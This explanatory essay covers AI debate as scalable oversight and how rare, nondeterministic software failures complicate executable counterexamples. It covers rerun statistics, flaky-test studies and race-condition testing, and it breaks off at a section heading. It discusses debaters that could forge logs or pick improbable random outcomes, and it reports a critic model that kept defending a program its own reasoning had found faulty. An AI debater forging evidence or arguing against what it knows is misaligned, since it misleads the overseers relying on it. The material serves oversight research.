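# Rare, nondeterministic and environment-dependent software failures as evidence in AI oversight debates

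## Why one failing test can settle a dispute, and when it cannot

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. It describes a zero-sum game in which both agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, a claim the paper leaves to experiment. Where that claim holds, an agent trying to win should tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie.

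In a debate about computer code, the defender says that a program is correct, the challenger says that it has a fault, and the judge often cannot read the program well enough to tell who is right. The challenger can offer unusually strong evidence in the form of an executable counterexample, which is a test, input or simulation that anyone can run to see the program fail. The judge can then check the claim by running the counterexample, without having to follow the argument.

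A judge cannot reliably confirm many real faults by rerunning the challenger's test once, because some programs fail in one run out of thousands and others fail only on certain machines. If the test passes, the judge has no easy way to tell a rare fault from an invented one.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

Irving and colleagues explain debate through complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. A finished sudoku, for example, is easy to check but much harder to produce. So a judge may be able to supervise a system that finds answers the judge could only check. In theory, debate goes further because each side can attack the other's answers. If both sides play perfectly, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need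 only a modest amount of memory, however long they take to solve. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy and do not expect trained models to match it.

"This program is correct" is a claim about every permitted input, so one bad input refutes it, much as one checkable witness proves a yes answer to an NP problem. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a statement that whenever an input x meets the conditions H(x), a proposition P(x) holds. A counterexample is an input x\* for which H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false. For programming-contest problems, a computer can check both conditions. A script confirms that x\* obeys the input rules, and then the suspect program A and a known correct program A\* both run on it. If A(x\*) ≠ A\*(x\*), A is wrong.

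Finding x\* is the hard part. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 subtly wrong contest programs and asked models for inputs that would break them. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on about 9%, although a model with its contest rating would be expected to solve nearly half of the problems. Models have become far stronger since that test in early 2025, but checking a proposed input still takes a single run.

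A weak judge gains a great deal from seeing test results. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review patches that an agent built on GPT-5.4 had written for open-source Python projects. They distinguish testimony, which is what the agent wrote about its own work, from grounded evidence, which is the result of a check run by the reviewing side. Given well-organised but unchecked evidence, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones. Given the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 patches correctly. With those results, even the smallest reviewer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, went from rejecting 75% of the good patches to rejecting none, and it caught 98% of the defective ones.

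The paper presents these figures as an upper bound, because new work has no official tests. Model-generated tests gave weaker results, and their failures were more reliable than their passes. A patch that failed such a test was defective 82% of the time, while a patch that passed was correct only 30% of the time.

### A claim to check, or testimony to believe

Those reviewers worked without an opponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested what an opponent adds. A strong model, acting as defender, writes a solution and argues for it. The same model also plays a critic, which states whether it agrees with the solution and challenges it only if it disagrees. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model decides whether the solution is right.

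Elasky and colleagues use consultancy as their baseline, in which one model argues for its answer and nobody replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate, but their consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap by letting the consultant defend its own solution.

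They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

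| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Right verdicts that involved the judge's own check, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
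| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge treated its statements as testimony to summarise and weigh against the defender's. These judges checked less with a critic than without one. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals.

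Five pairings is a small sample, and the three that succeeded are also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. The gain on code also depends on the set-up. It fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt, and to 3.3 with a judge as large as the debaters.

In one contest problem, a concrete test led the judge to reverse its verdict. The task gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or the answer "No" if there is none. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 nodes adds at least 1. The defender's program rejected s as too small only when it was below n, rather than below 2n − 1. A judge that saw the program alone traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved it. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. No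 such tree exists, since the minimum is 5, but the program prints "Yes" and a tree whose sum is 5. The judge then correctly rejected the program, which passes only 4 of the 10 hidden tests.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with this reversal, but the full transcript in their appendix supports this only in part. The critic had officially agreed with the program. It had traced the input n = 2, s = 2, on which the program is also wrong, and marked it as a pass. In the reasoning recorded with its first speech, the critic then worked out the correct minimum and noticed the problem with its own trace, but kept defending the program because its instructions told it not to change position. The defender dismissed the case as extreme. The judge built the decisive input itself, though the critic's doubt may well have pointed it in the right direction. The verdict is secure because anyone can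 run the program on "3 3" and check the answer.

In a debate between the gpt-oss models, by contrast, the challenger correctly named an input, n = 0, on which the program prints 4 instead of 1, but the judge ruled for the defender with a stated confidence of 0.99. (The challenger misreported the output as 0, which did not affect the point.) The judge wrote out a table of checks and credited the program with a special rule for zero that the code does not contain. It had traced the code by hand, as the judges in these experiments generally did. Running the program once with n = 0 would have settled the dispute, but an executable counterexample is stronger evidence than testimony only if someone executes it.

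### What a rerun takes for granted

All of this assumes that a rerun gives the same result. The notation A(x\*) includes this assumption, because in it a program's output depends only on its input.

Irving and colleagues note a related difficulty in their own proposal, that debate works only if the evidence a debater reveals cannot be a lie. Arguing over a coin flip, they say, is useless if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In the only experiment they report, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a small classifier. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one. With six pixels revealed, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues also describe a way to debate the outcome of a long simulation, but concede that it works only when the simulation is deterministic. If chance enters at each step, a dishonest debater can pick the random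 outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols for computations that involve chance.

A program failure that happened once, on the challenger's machine, is much like the covered coin. Engineers call a failure nondeterministic if it occurs in some runs but not others with the same code and input. Its failure rate, p, is the probability that one run fails under stated conditions. A deterministic failure has a p of 1, so one rerun is enough to confirm it. If the failure is nondeterministic, p is between 0 and 1, and when p is small a rerun will almost certainly pass. The conditions must be stated because the same program's failure rate may be very different on an idle laptop and a busy server.

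### Four kinds of failure that a rerun may miss

A race is a fault whose effect depends on the order in which machines or threads (sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time) act. In *Race Conditions*, a chapter of an online textbook from Kansas State University, a program changes a shared number in three steps: it reads the number, computes the new value and writes that value back. Suppose two threads each add one to a counter that starts at 0.

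| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | computes 0 + 1 | | 0 |
| 4 | | computes 0 + 1 | 0 |
| 5 | writes 1 | | 1 |
| 6 | | writes 1 | 1 |

The counter stands at 1 after two additions because thread B has overwritten thread A's work, an error programmers call a lost update. The fault lies in the interleaving, or schedule, which is the order in which the threads' steps ran. Each thread is correct on its own. Six steps, three per thread, can interleave in 20 ways, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the correct answer of 2. The program can still pass nearly every test, because the three steps take a tiny fraction of a second and two threads seldom reach them at the same moment. In a variant from a University of Hawaii course, one thread adds 1 to a variable and another subtracts 1. If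 the variable starts at 1, it can end as 0, 1 or 2.

A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code. Races cause many of these, but *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) cites a classification of 201 fixes in 51 Java projects that lists ten causes, including network communication, the clock and deliberate randomness. The most common were waiting for a slow operation to finish, concurrency (several threads running at once) and dependence on the order in which the tests run. The same paper cites a survey of 22,352 Python projects that identified 7,571 flaky tests among 876,186, a little under 1%. Sometimes the mistake is in the test rather than the program. One failure report in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), a study of SAP's HANA database, came from a test that expected results in a fixed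 order when the database had returned them unordered. The test is wrong in such a case if the query didn't ask for sorted results.

Other failures appear only at scale. A time limit that is long enough for ten machines may be too short for ten thousand, and a buffer that never fills in testing may overflow under real traffic. Even with the full code and the exact input, the judge may be unable to see the failure without running the whole system under load.

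Finally, a failure may depend on the hardware or environment, such as the processor, the operating system, the version of a library or a remote server. Elasky and colleagues describe examples from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks. One of its tests rejects every valid solution on Apple's macOS with version 3.8 or later of the plotting library matplotlib. Another relies on a web address that now returns an error. Such a failure can happen on every run on the challenger's machine but never on the judge's, even when both report honestly.

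### Three questions that come apart

When the judge enters "3 3" into the tree program and gets an impossible tree, that single run establishes three things. The judge saw the failure happen. The program is at fault, because the input was legal and the output breaks the rules of the task. And the failure will happen again whenever anybody enters those numbers. Since the judge learns all three at once, there is usually no reason to distinguish them.

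A nondeterministic failure can leave a dispute unsettled. The challenger may have only a log to show that the failure happened, and a debater could have forged or misread that log. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the log is testimony until someone on the judge's side reproduces the failure it records.

A test may fail even when the program is correct. Guo and colleagues found that an execution error unrelated to the patch led a reviewer to reject four out of five correct patches. Elasky and colleagues had a similar problem with BigCodeBench. In their earlier experiments, debate raised the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions to 90%, against 30% for judges who saw the solution alone. They attribute the rise to unclear specifications and faulty tests, and an automated review later flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Ambiguous wording was the most frequent problem, but the benchmark's maintainers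 also acknowledge flaky tests and network requests that time out. In a debate, a challenger can therefore truthfully cite a failed test against a correct program.

A real failure caused by a fault in the program may recur every night or once in a decade. How often it recurs depends on p, the probability that a run fails, and on how closely the conditions of the reported run resemble those in which people will use the program.

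### The queue example

An invented case shows how these questions could arise in a debate. A company runs a work queue, which is software in which some threads add items of work and others remove them. Each new item goes into the next free slot, and a shared variable holds that slot's number. In the old version, a lock allowed only one thread at a time to use the variable. An AI system has written a patch that replaces the lock with a faster mechanism.

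The defender says that the patched queue delivers every item exactly once. The challenger says that it loses an item about once in 2,000 runs of a fixed test on a named machine. In each run, eight threads deposit a total of 10,000 items, and the test counts how many come out. The challenger attributes the loss to a lost update, in which two threads occasionally read the same slot number and both store an item there, so the later item overwrites the earlier one. As evidence, the challenger submits the log of a run in which 10,000 items went in and 9,999 came out.

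The judge runs the test once and gets a count of 10,000. The defender is wrong to say that this disposes of the charge, because if the challenger is right about the rate, 1,999 runs in 2,000 would give the same result. The challenger is also wrong to say that the log already proves the fault. The log may be false, and even a genuine log may record a miscount by the test. The test tallies arriving items in a shared variable, and if several threads update that variable without a lock, the test could lose an update even though the queue works perfectly.

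## Repeated runs: how many are needed and what they show

In the queue example, the judge ran the test once and counted 10,000 items, which does almost nothing to settle the dispute. The obvious next step is to run the test many more times. The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate and can be found with a short calculation. The same calculation shows how much the defender can claim if every run passes.

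### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose that each run fails with probability p and that the result of one run has no effect on the next. One run passes with probability 1 − p, two runs both pass with probability (1 − p)², and n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n runs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The challenger puts p, the chance that a single run fails, at 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005. A judge who tests a faulty queue 100 times therefore has only about a 5% chance of seeing it lose an item (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Even 2,000 runs give a chance of just 63%. Batches of 2,000 runs average one failure each, but some contain two or three and many contain none.

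For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the judge needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or 5,990 runs for the queue. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the number of runs needed is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate (p) | Chance in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 10,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
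| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 2,000 (the queue) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 29,956 |

Running the queue test 5,990 times takes about 100 minutes if each run takes one second. A test of a whole system could easily take ten minutes per run, and 5,990 runs would then take about six weeks on one machine.

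Developers rarely rerun anything that often. GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests code automatically. Of the builds that developers reran there, 91.6% got exactly one rerun, according to *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026). Google reruns a failed test ten times, but *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (Lam, Winter and colleagues, 2020) suggests that five or fewer reruns would be enough.

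These small numbers make sense because developers usually start with a failure and want to know whether the same test can also pass. A single pass marks the test as flaky, and when failures are rare, almost any rerun will pass. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) calculated in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* that one rerun is enough, with 95% confidence, for most of the flaky tests they studied whose failures did not depend on test order.

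The judge in the queue debate has the opposite problem. Passes are plentiful, and the judge needs another failure.

### What a clean record rules out

If all n runs pass, the failure rate could still be above zero. A common convention takes as its upper limit the rate p at which all n runs would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

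If a failure does not appear in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators still rely on it when a side effect has not shown up in a trial.

For 100 clean runs the limit is 2.95%, so the defender can fairly say that the queue probably fails in fewer than 3% of runs. But the challenger alleged a rate of 0.05%, about sixty times lower, and 100 clean runs are almost no evidence against that claim. Lowering the limit to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, takes 5,990 clean runs, the same number as before because the equation is the same.

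The 95% in these statements means that if the true failure rate were at or above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the queue is sound, which also depends on how plausible the alleged fault was before the runs.

The limit is also not an estimate of the rate. According to the paper on safety signals, regulators who use the rule to assign frequencies can list an unobserved side effect as more common than it really is. A challenger would make the same mistake by citing 100 clean runs as evidence that the queue fails 3% of the time.

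### When some of the runs fail

A single failure in the judge's own runs disproves the claim that the test never fails, however many runs passed. The failure rate remains uncertain, though, and a handful of failures gives a less precise estimate of it than people tend to expect.

Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, use the Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p̂ is the share of runs that failed, the 95% interval contains every rate p that satisfies

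|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In words, it keeps every rate that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence.

Say the judge makes 2,000 runs of the patched queue and one of them loses an item. This matches the challenger's figure exactly, yet the interval stretches from about 1 in 11,300 to 1 in 350. With five failures in 10,000 runs the observed share is the same, and the interval narrows to between 1 in 4,700 and 1 in 850. (Both intervals assume that the judge fixed the number of runs in advance. Stopping at the first failure calls for different arithmetic.)

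This uncertainty affects how many further runs to plan. Kim and colleagues consider a test that failed once in 10,000 runs. If that is the true failure rate, 3/p implies that another 30,000 runs should give a 95% chance of seeing a second failure. But the lower end of the interval is about 1.8 in 100,000, and a tester who wants to allow for that needs roughly 169,000 runs. A challenger whose only evidence is one failure from a long testing campaign therefore can't say with much precision how many runs the judge should make.

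### How rare recorded failures are

Measurements of real software suggest that a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is fairly ordinary, though it may seem chosen to make the judge's task hard.

Kim and colleagues studied Terra, the core library of Qiskit, an open-source toolkit for programming quantum computers. The tests themselves run on conventional machines. They ran the full test suite 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which used about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 distinct tests, 62 were flaky, meaning that they both passed and failed on the same release. The median failure rate of those 62 was 9 in 10,000 runs. Thirty-four of them failed at most once in 1,000 runs, while three failed in at least 99% of runs. Of the 62, 52 were flaky in more than one release.

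The largest comparable study of Java software is *FlakeFlagger*, by Alshammari, Morris and colleagues. It also used 10,000 runs, covering the test suites of 24 open-source projects, and found 811 flaky tests among 22,245. The researchers estimated from the failure rates that 10 reruns would have caught about 26% of the 811, 100 reruns 45%, and even 1,000 reruns only 67%.

Even those percentages overstate the share of flaky tests that a small number of runs finds, because they leave out the flaky tests that 10,000 runs missed. An earlier project had recorded 70 flaky tests in the same versions of the code, not counting tests whose result depends on running order. Only 28 of them proved flaky again in the 10,000 runs. Alshammari and colleagues read the old logs for the other 42 and confirmed that those tests had been flaky too.

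Gruber and colleagues estimated that far fewer runs are needed. In the survey of Python projects mentioned earlier, they ran every test 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in shuffled orders. They estimated that about 170 runs give a 95% chance of exposing a typical flaky test. By the 3/p rule, this corresponds to a failure rate a little under 2%, some twenty times the Qiskit median.

| Study | Software | Runs of each test | Median failure rate of the flaky tests |
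|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber and colleagues | Python projects | 200 in fixed order | a little under 2% (implied by the 170 runs) |
| Alshammari and colleagues | 24 Java projects | 10,000 | below 1% |
| Lam and colleagues | 26 Java modules | 4,000 | below 0.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qiskit Terra | 10,000 per release | 0.09% |

Much of the gap comes from the number of runs. A study can only measure the flaky tests it catches, and a short study mainly catches the ones that fail often. A test that fails at the Qiskit median rate has about a 16% chance of failing at least once in 200 runs, so Gruber and colleagues would have missed most such tests. This fits their data, in which new flaky tests whose failures did not depend on running order were still turning up after 150 runs at nearly the same pace as before. They calculated that they had probably found at least 61% of this group, assuming that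 the undiscovered tests fail about as often as the discovered ones. That assumption is generous, because tests that fail rarely are more likely to stay undiscovered.

*A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias for developers who start from a failure. Its rule labels a failure flaky if at least one of R reruns passes, and persistent otherwise. Raising R can change a label from persistent to flaky but never the reverse, so using few reruns can leave some flaky failures labeled persistent.

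The estimates also cover different things. The figure of 170 excludes tests whose result depends on the order they run in, for which 31 shuffled runs were enough, and tests that failed because of the machine rather than the project. These two groups made up 87% of the flaky tests that Gruber and colleagues found. Alshammari and colleagues kept the order fixed but included failures from network trouble and other outside causes. Also, 170 is the number of runs needed for one typical test, whereas 26%, 45% and 67% are shares of a whole collection of flaky tests. The two studies roughly agree where they can be compared most directly, since ten reruns would expose about 26% of the flaky Java tests and up to 33% of the flaky Python tests that do not depend on order.

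The software and the test conditions also matter. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) found that between 49% and 70% of the system tests for SAP's database HANA, which exercise the whole product, were flaky, and the share rose with the number of repetitions. Most of the flaky tests failed in 1% to 20% of runs, and time limits caused about 70% of the flaky failures. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, worked in a controlled environment. Qiskit's developers pointed out that the first set-up ran more tests in parallel than the developers normally would, and when the researchers reduced the parallelism, flakiness fell.

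Lam and colleagues studied a Java test that failed in 0.3% of runs as part of its suite but in 58.6% of runs on its own. When run alone, the test often exceeded a time limit because it had to create threads that an earlier test in the suite would otherwise have created.

These studies are limited evidence about the queue because they all measure flaky tests, not faults in products, and a sound program can have a flaky test. Few of the failures in Qiskit seem to have been races. Kim and colleagues traced the flakiness of 30 of the 62 tests to rounding in numerical calculations and that of only one to threads running at the same time, though they call these labels exploratory. So we can't tell from these data how often a typical race occurs. But they do make it unreasonable for a defender to dismiss a 1-in-2,000 failure as too rare to be real, or for a judge to treat 100 reruns as a thorough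 search.

### Whether the patch is to blame

A failure in the patched queue doesn't prove that the patch caused it, because the old queue may have lost items too without anyone noticing. Running both versions under the same conditions and comparing the results is the way to find out.

Suppose the judge runs each version 2,000 times. The old queue never loses an item, and the patched queue loses one in five runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if the patch made no difference. Under that assumption, the five failures were equally likely to land anywhere among the 4,000 runs. The chance that all five landed among the 2,000 patched runs is

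(2000 × 1999 × 1998 × 1997 × 1996) / (4000 × 3999 × 3998 × 3997 × 3996) ≈ 0.031

or about 3%. It is nearly the chance of five heads in a row with a fair coin. If the judge also wants to count the opposite result, with all five failures on the old version, the probability doubles to 6%. Whether the evidence passes the customary 5% threshold therefore depends on which question the judge asked beforehand. Here the challenger had said in advance that the patched version would be the worse one, so the 3% figure is the fair one to use. It is decent evidence, though well short of the certainty that an executable counterexample provides.

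Five failures in 2,000 runs would also be more than the challenger predicted. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, five or more failures would occur about 0.4% of the time. The Wilson interval for the rate runs from 1 in 940 to 1 in 170. The challenger would have been wrong about the rate but apparently right about the patch, and a judge should treat these as separate findings.

If the rate really is 1 in 2,000, five failures will take about 10,000 runs on average, and the old version would need another 10,000 for comparison. When both versions get the same number of runs, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how many failures there are and how they divide between the versions. If both versions fail at the same rate, the chance that all five failures occur in the new one is about 3%, whether each version ran 2,000 times or 10,000 times.

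Fewer runs of the patched version are needed if the old version is quicker to run, or has already been tested heavily under the same conditions, so that it can supply more of the runs. Suppose the old queue has 20,000 clean runs and the patched queue fails twice in 2,000. Those two failures would be hard to attribute to chance, because if the patch made no difference, both would fall among the 2,000 patched runs out of 22,000 only about 0.8% of the time.

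Running tests under "the same conditions" means keeping many things the same, including the order in which the tests run. Lam and colleagues ran the same Java tests in different orders and compared the failure rates using a chi-squared test, a standard check for differences between groups. For 70 of the 98 tests they could compare, the failure rate differed significantly between orders. If the judge runs all the old-version tests on Monday and all the patched ones on Tuesday, anything else that changed on Tuesday could also explain a difference in failure rates. Alternating the versions on the same machines, or picking the version at random before each run, removes most of this problem.

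Even if the difference is clear, the test's own tally may be losing updates. The old queue's lock made threads wait for each other, which may have kept them from updating the tally at the same time. The faster patch would remove that accidental protection, so the test would fail more often even though the queue never loses an item. The judge can tell whether the queue or the tally is at fault by numbering the items and having each thread keep its own list of those it received. If an item is on none of the lists, the queue lost it.

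### When runs are not independent

Everything so far assumes that one run has no effect on the next, which is often wrong for flaky tests in general.

Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, went back to the 10,000 runs behind FlakeFlagger to see whether different tests fail together. They used 810 of the 811 flaky tests, because one had no error messages to examine. For each pair of tests, they took the set of runs in which the first failed, A, and the set in which the second failed, B, and measured the distance between them:

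1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if two tests always failed in the same runs and 1 if they never failed in the same run. Grouping tests that were close together produced 45 clusters, which average 13.5 tests each and contain 606 of the 810 tests (75%).

In Apache Ambari, a server-management tool, two login tests failed in the same 8 of the 10,000 runs. Two unrelated tests with that failure rate would be expected to share 0.0064 failing runs. Both tests had tried to open a network connection and been refused. In Alluxio, a data-storage system, one cluster contains 113 of the project's 116 flaky tests. After reading the error messages, the researchers attributed 25 of the clusters to networking problems and 14 to outside services or libraries. A challenger who presents 113 failing tests may therefore have evidence of only one network outage.

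FlakeFlagger's overall figures of 26%, 45% and 67% depend heavily on a few shared causes, because each test in a large cluster counts separately. In Alluxio, for example, the estimated share of flaky tests that reruns would expose rises from 0% at ten reruns to 91% at 100, probably because nearly all of these tests share one cause and fail at similar rates.

Parry and colleagues measured a link between different tests in the same run, whereas the detection formula requires successive runs of one test to be independent. An outage that outlasts one run will also affect the next, but a cluster alone doesn't prove that runs are linked. Alshammari and colleagues rebooted the machine after every run so that leftovers from one run could not affect the next, but a reboot doesn't fix a faulty network outside the machine.

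Gruber and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They noticed that failures often occurred in clusters on one machine. They had split their 200 fixed-order runs into ten blocks of 20. Each block ran without a break on a single machine, and hours passed between blocks. For 2,158 tests, 28% of the flaky ones, the result changed between blocks but never within one. Typical causes were a full disk or a software package that had failed to install. For such a test, 20 runs in one block provide no more information than a single run, and all 200 runs provide no more than ten.

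Lam and colleagues describe three network tests that had no fixed failure rate. The tests shared a pool of 152 port numbers, which identify connections on a machine. Each test marked the port it used by creating a file, and nothing deleted the files. Fifty rounds of the three tests used up 150 ports. In round 51 two tests passed and one failed, and from round 52 onward all three failed. Because the researchers moved to a fresh virtual machine after every 100 rounds, the recorded failure rates were 49% and 50%. A judge who made 50 runs on a fresh machine would have seen no failures, and the rule of three would have put the rate below 6%. If the judge had started a new machine for each run, no number of runs would have produced a failure.

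Not every test behaves this way. Lam and colleagues also counted how often each test failed several times in a row. Of the 84 tests that failed under more than one running order, 48 never failed twice in succession. Treating runs as independent may therefore be a reasonable approximation for many failures, but the judge has to check whether it is.

The queue example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the lost update can happen only if the operating system places the threads on the processor in a certain way at start-up, which it does in 1 start-up out of 20. After such a start-up, 1 run in 100 loses an item, and after any other, none does. Averaged over start-ups, the failure rate is 1 in 2,000, as the challenger says. If the judge restarts the machine before every run, 6,000 runs give the expected 95% chance of seeing a failure. With 60 restarts and 100 runs after each, the chance is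 about 86%. If the judge starts the machine once and makes all 6,000 runs in a row, the chance is 5%, because 19 times out of 20 the fault cannot occur until someone restarts the machine. The defender could then truthfully report 6,000 passes, even though together they would be about as weak as evidence as a single pass.

Kim and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures. Shared machine state, warmed-up caches and changes in processor speed can all link successive runs, and when failures cluster, the gaps between them are longer than the simple formula predicts. In a possible example from their results, release 0.45.2 of Qiskit Terra had no flaky tests in 10,000 runs, while the releases just before and after it had 21 and 18. A test failing at the study's median rate would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing 10,000 independent runs, so luck is a poor explanation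 for so many tests ceasing to fail at once, and something in the code or the conditions had probably changed.

A judge can guard against this by spreading the runs over several machines, restarts and times of day, and recording the machine, restart and time for each run. If the failures cluster, the number of separate machines or restarts is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of runs.

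## Stress testing and controlled thread scheduling

At the ordinary failure rate of 1 in 2,000, a judge needs 5,990 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the queue lose an item. If the challenger can raise the rate to 1 in 10, the judge needs only 29. The alleged fault is a race, so a tester can raise the rate by making the harmful order of steps more likely. This can be done by overloading the machine, adding delays, or controlling which thread runs next. The judge can then see the failure sooner, but the defender can object that the challenger manufactured it.

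### Load, delays and bug amplification

Stress testing means running a program many times under heavy load. A busy machine interrupts threads more often, occasionally after a thread has read the queue's slot number but before it has updated it. Testers can also insert short random pauses where threads interact, which gives other threads more time to run before the paused thread continues.

Both methods let the operating system control the order of execution, and they often fail to expose bugs. *SysPro* (2026) describes a test on 19 known bugs that arise between concurrent processes. Two hours of random repetition per bug reproduced none of them, while a tool guided by the original bug reports reproduced 18. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) reports that three of six faulty programs never failed in a million runs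 each under heavy load. Random pauses exposed the fault in only one of those three.

One reason is that stress testing tends to repeat the same few event orders. In one of the six programs, Burckhardt and colleagues tracked 168 pairs of events that could occur in either order. Thousands of stress runs covered no more than 20% of the possibilities.

*Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (Weiss, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the conditions under which a program fails most often. The method needs no access to the code. It varies settings that affect timing, such as workload and the length of delays, and records which runs fail. A statistical model trained on these results predicts which settings are most likely to cause a failure. Each round tries 100 random settings and 100 that the model ranks highly, then retrains the model on the results.

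On 17 small programs with known bugs, this method found settings that triggered the bugs much more often than those found by random search. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of averages for the full budget of 3,900 test cases. In one passage the best setting triggers the bug 87% of the time, against 39% for random search, and in another the figures are 59.8% and 13.6%. The threads were simulated and ran on a virtual clock, so the results may not carry over to real software. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little help when a failure doesn't depend on any setting the tester can change.

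Amplification could still be very useful in a debate. If the challenger finds a setting under which the queue fails in 60% of runs, the judge needs only four runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

The judge should do those runs afresh, though, because the highest failure rate found in a long search usually overstates the true rate. Suppose the challenger tries 100 settings, with 30 runs of each, and the true failure rate is 1% under all of them. There is a 97% chance that at least one setting will fail two or more times, giving an observed rate of at least 6.7%. Weiss and colleagues guard against this by rerunning the selected settings many more times before reporting a rate.

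### Taking over the schedule

In controlled scheduling, a tool rather than the operating system decides which thread runs next. The tool pauses each thread before it does something that could affect another thread, such as reading a shared variable or taking a lock, and then lets one thread proceed. The tool can save the list of choices it made during a run and replay them.

Even a small program has too many possible schedules to test them all, so most tools sample them at random. The simplest method, called a random walk, picks an available thread at random at each step, but it can do very badly. *Partial Order Aware Concurrency Sampling* (Yuan, Yang and Gu, 2018) describes a program in which thread A begins by checking that a variable is 0, and thread B sets it to 1 in its m-th step. The check fails only if B takes all m steps before A takes any. A random walk produces this order with probability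 1/2ᵐ, which is less than one in a million when m is 20. A tester could produce it every time by letting B run first.

### Probabilistic Concurrency Testing

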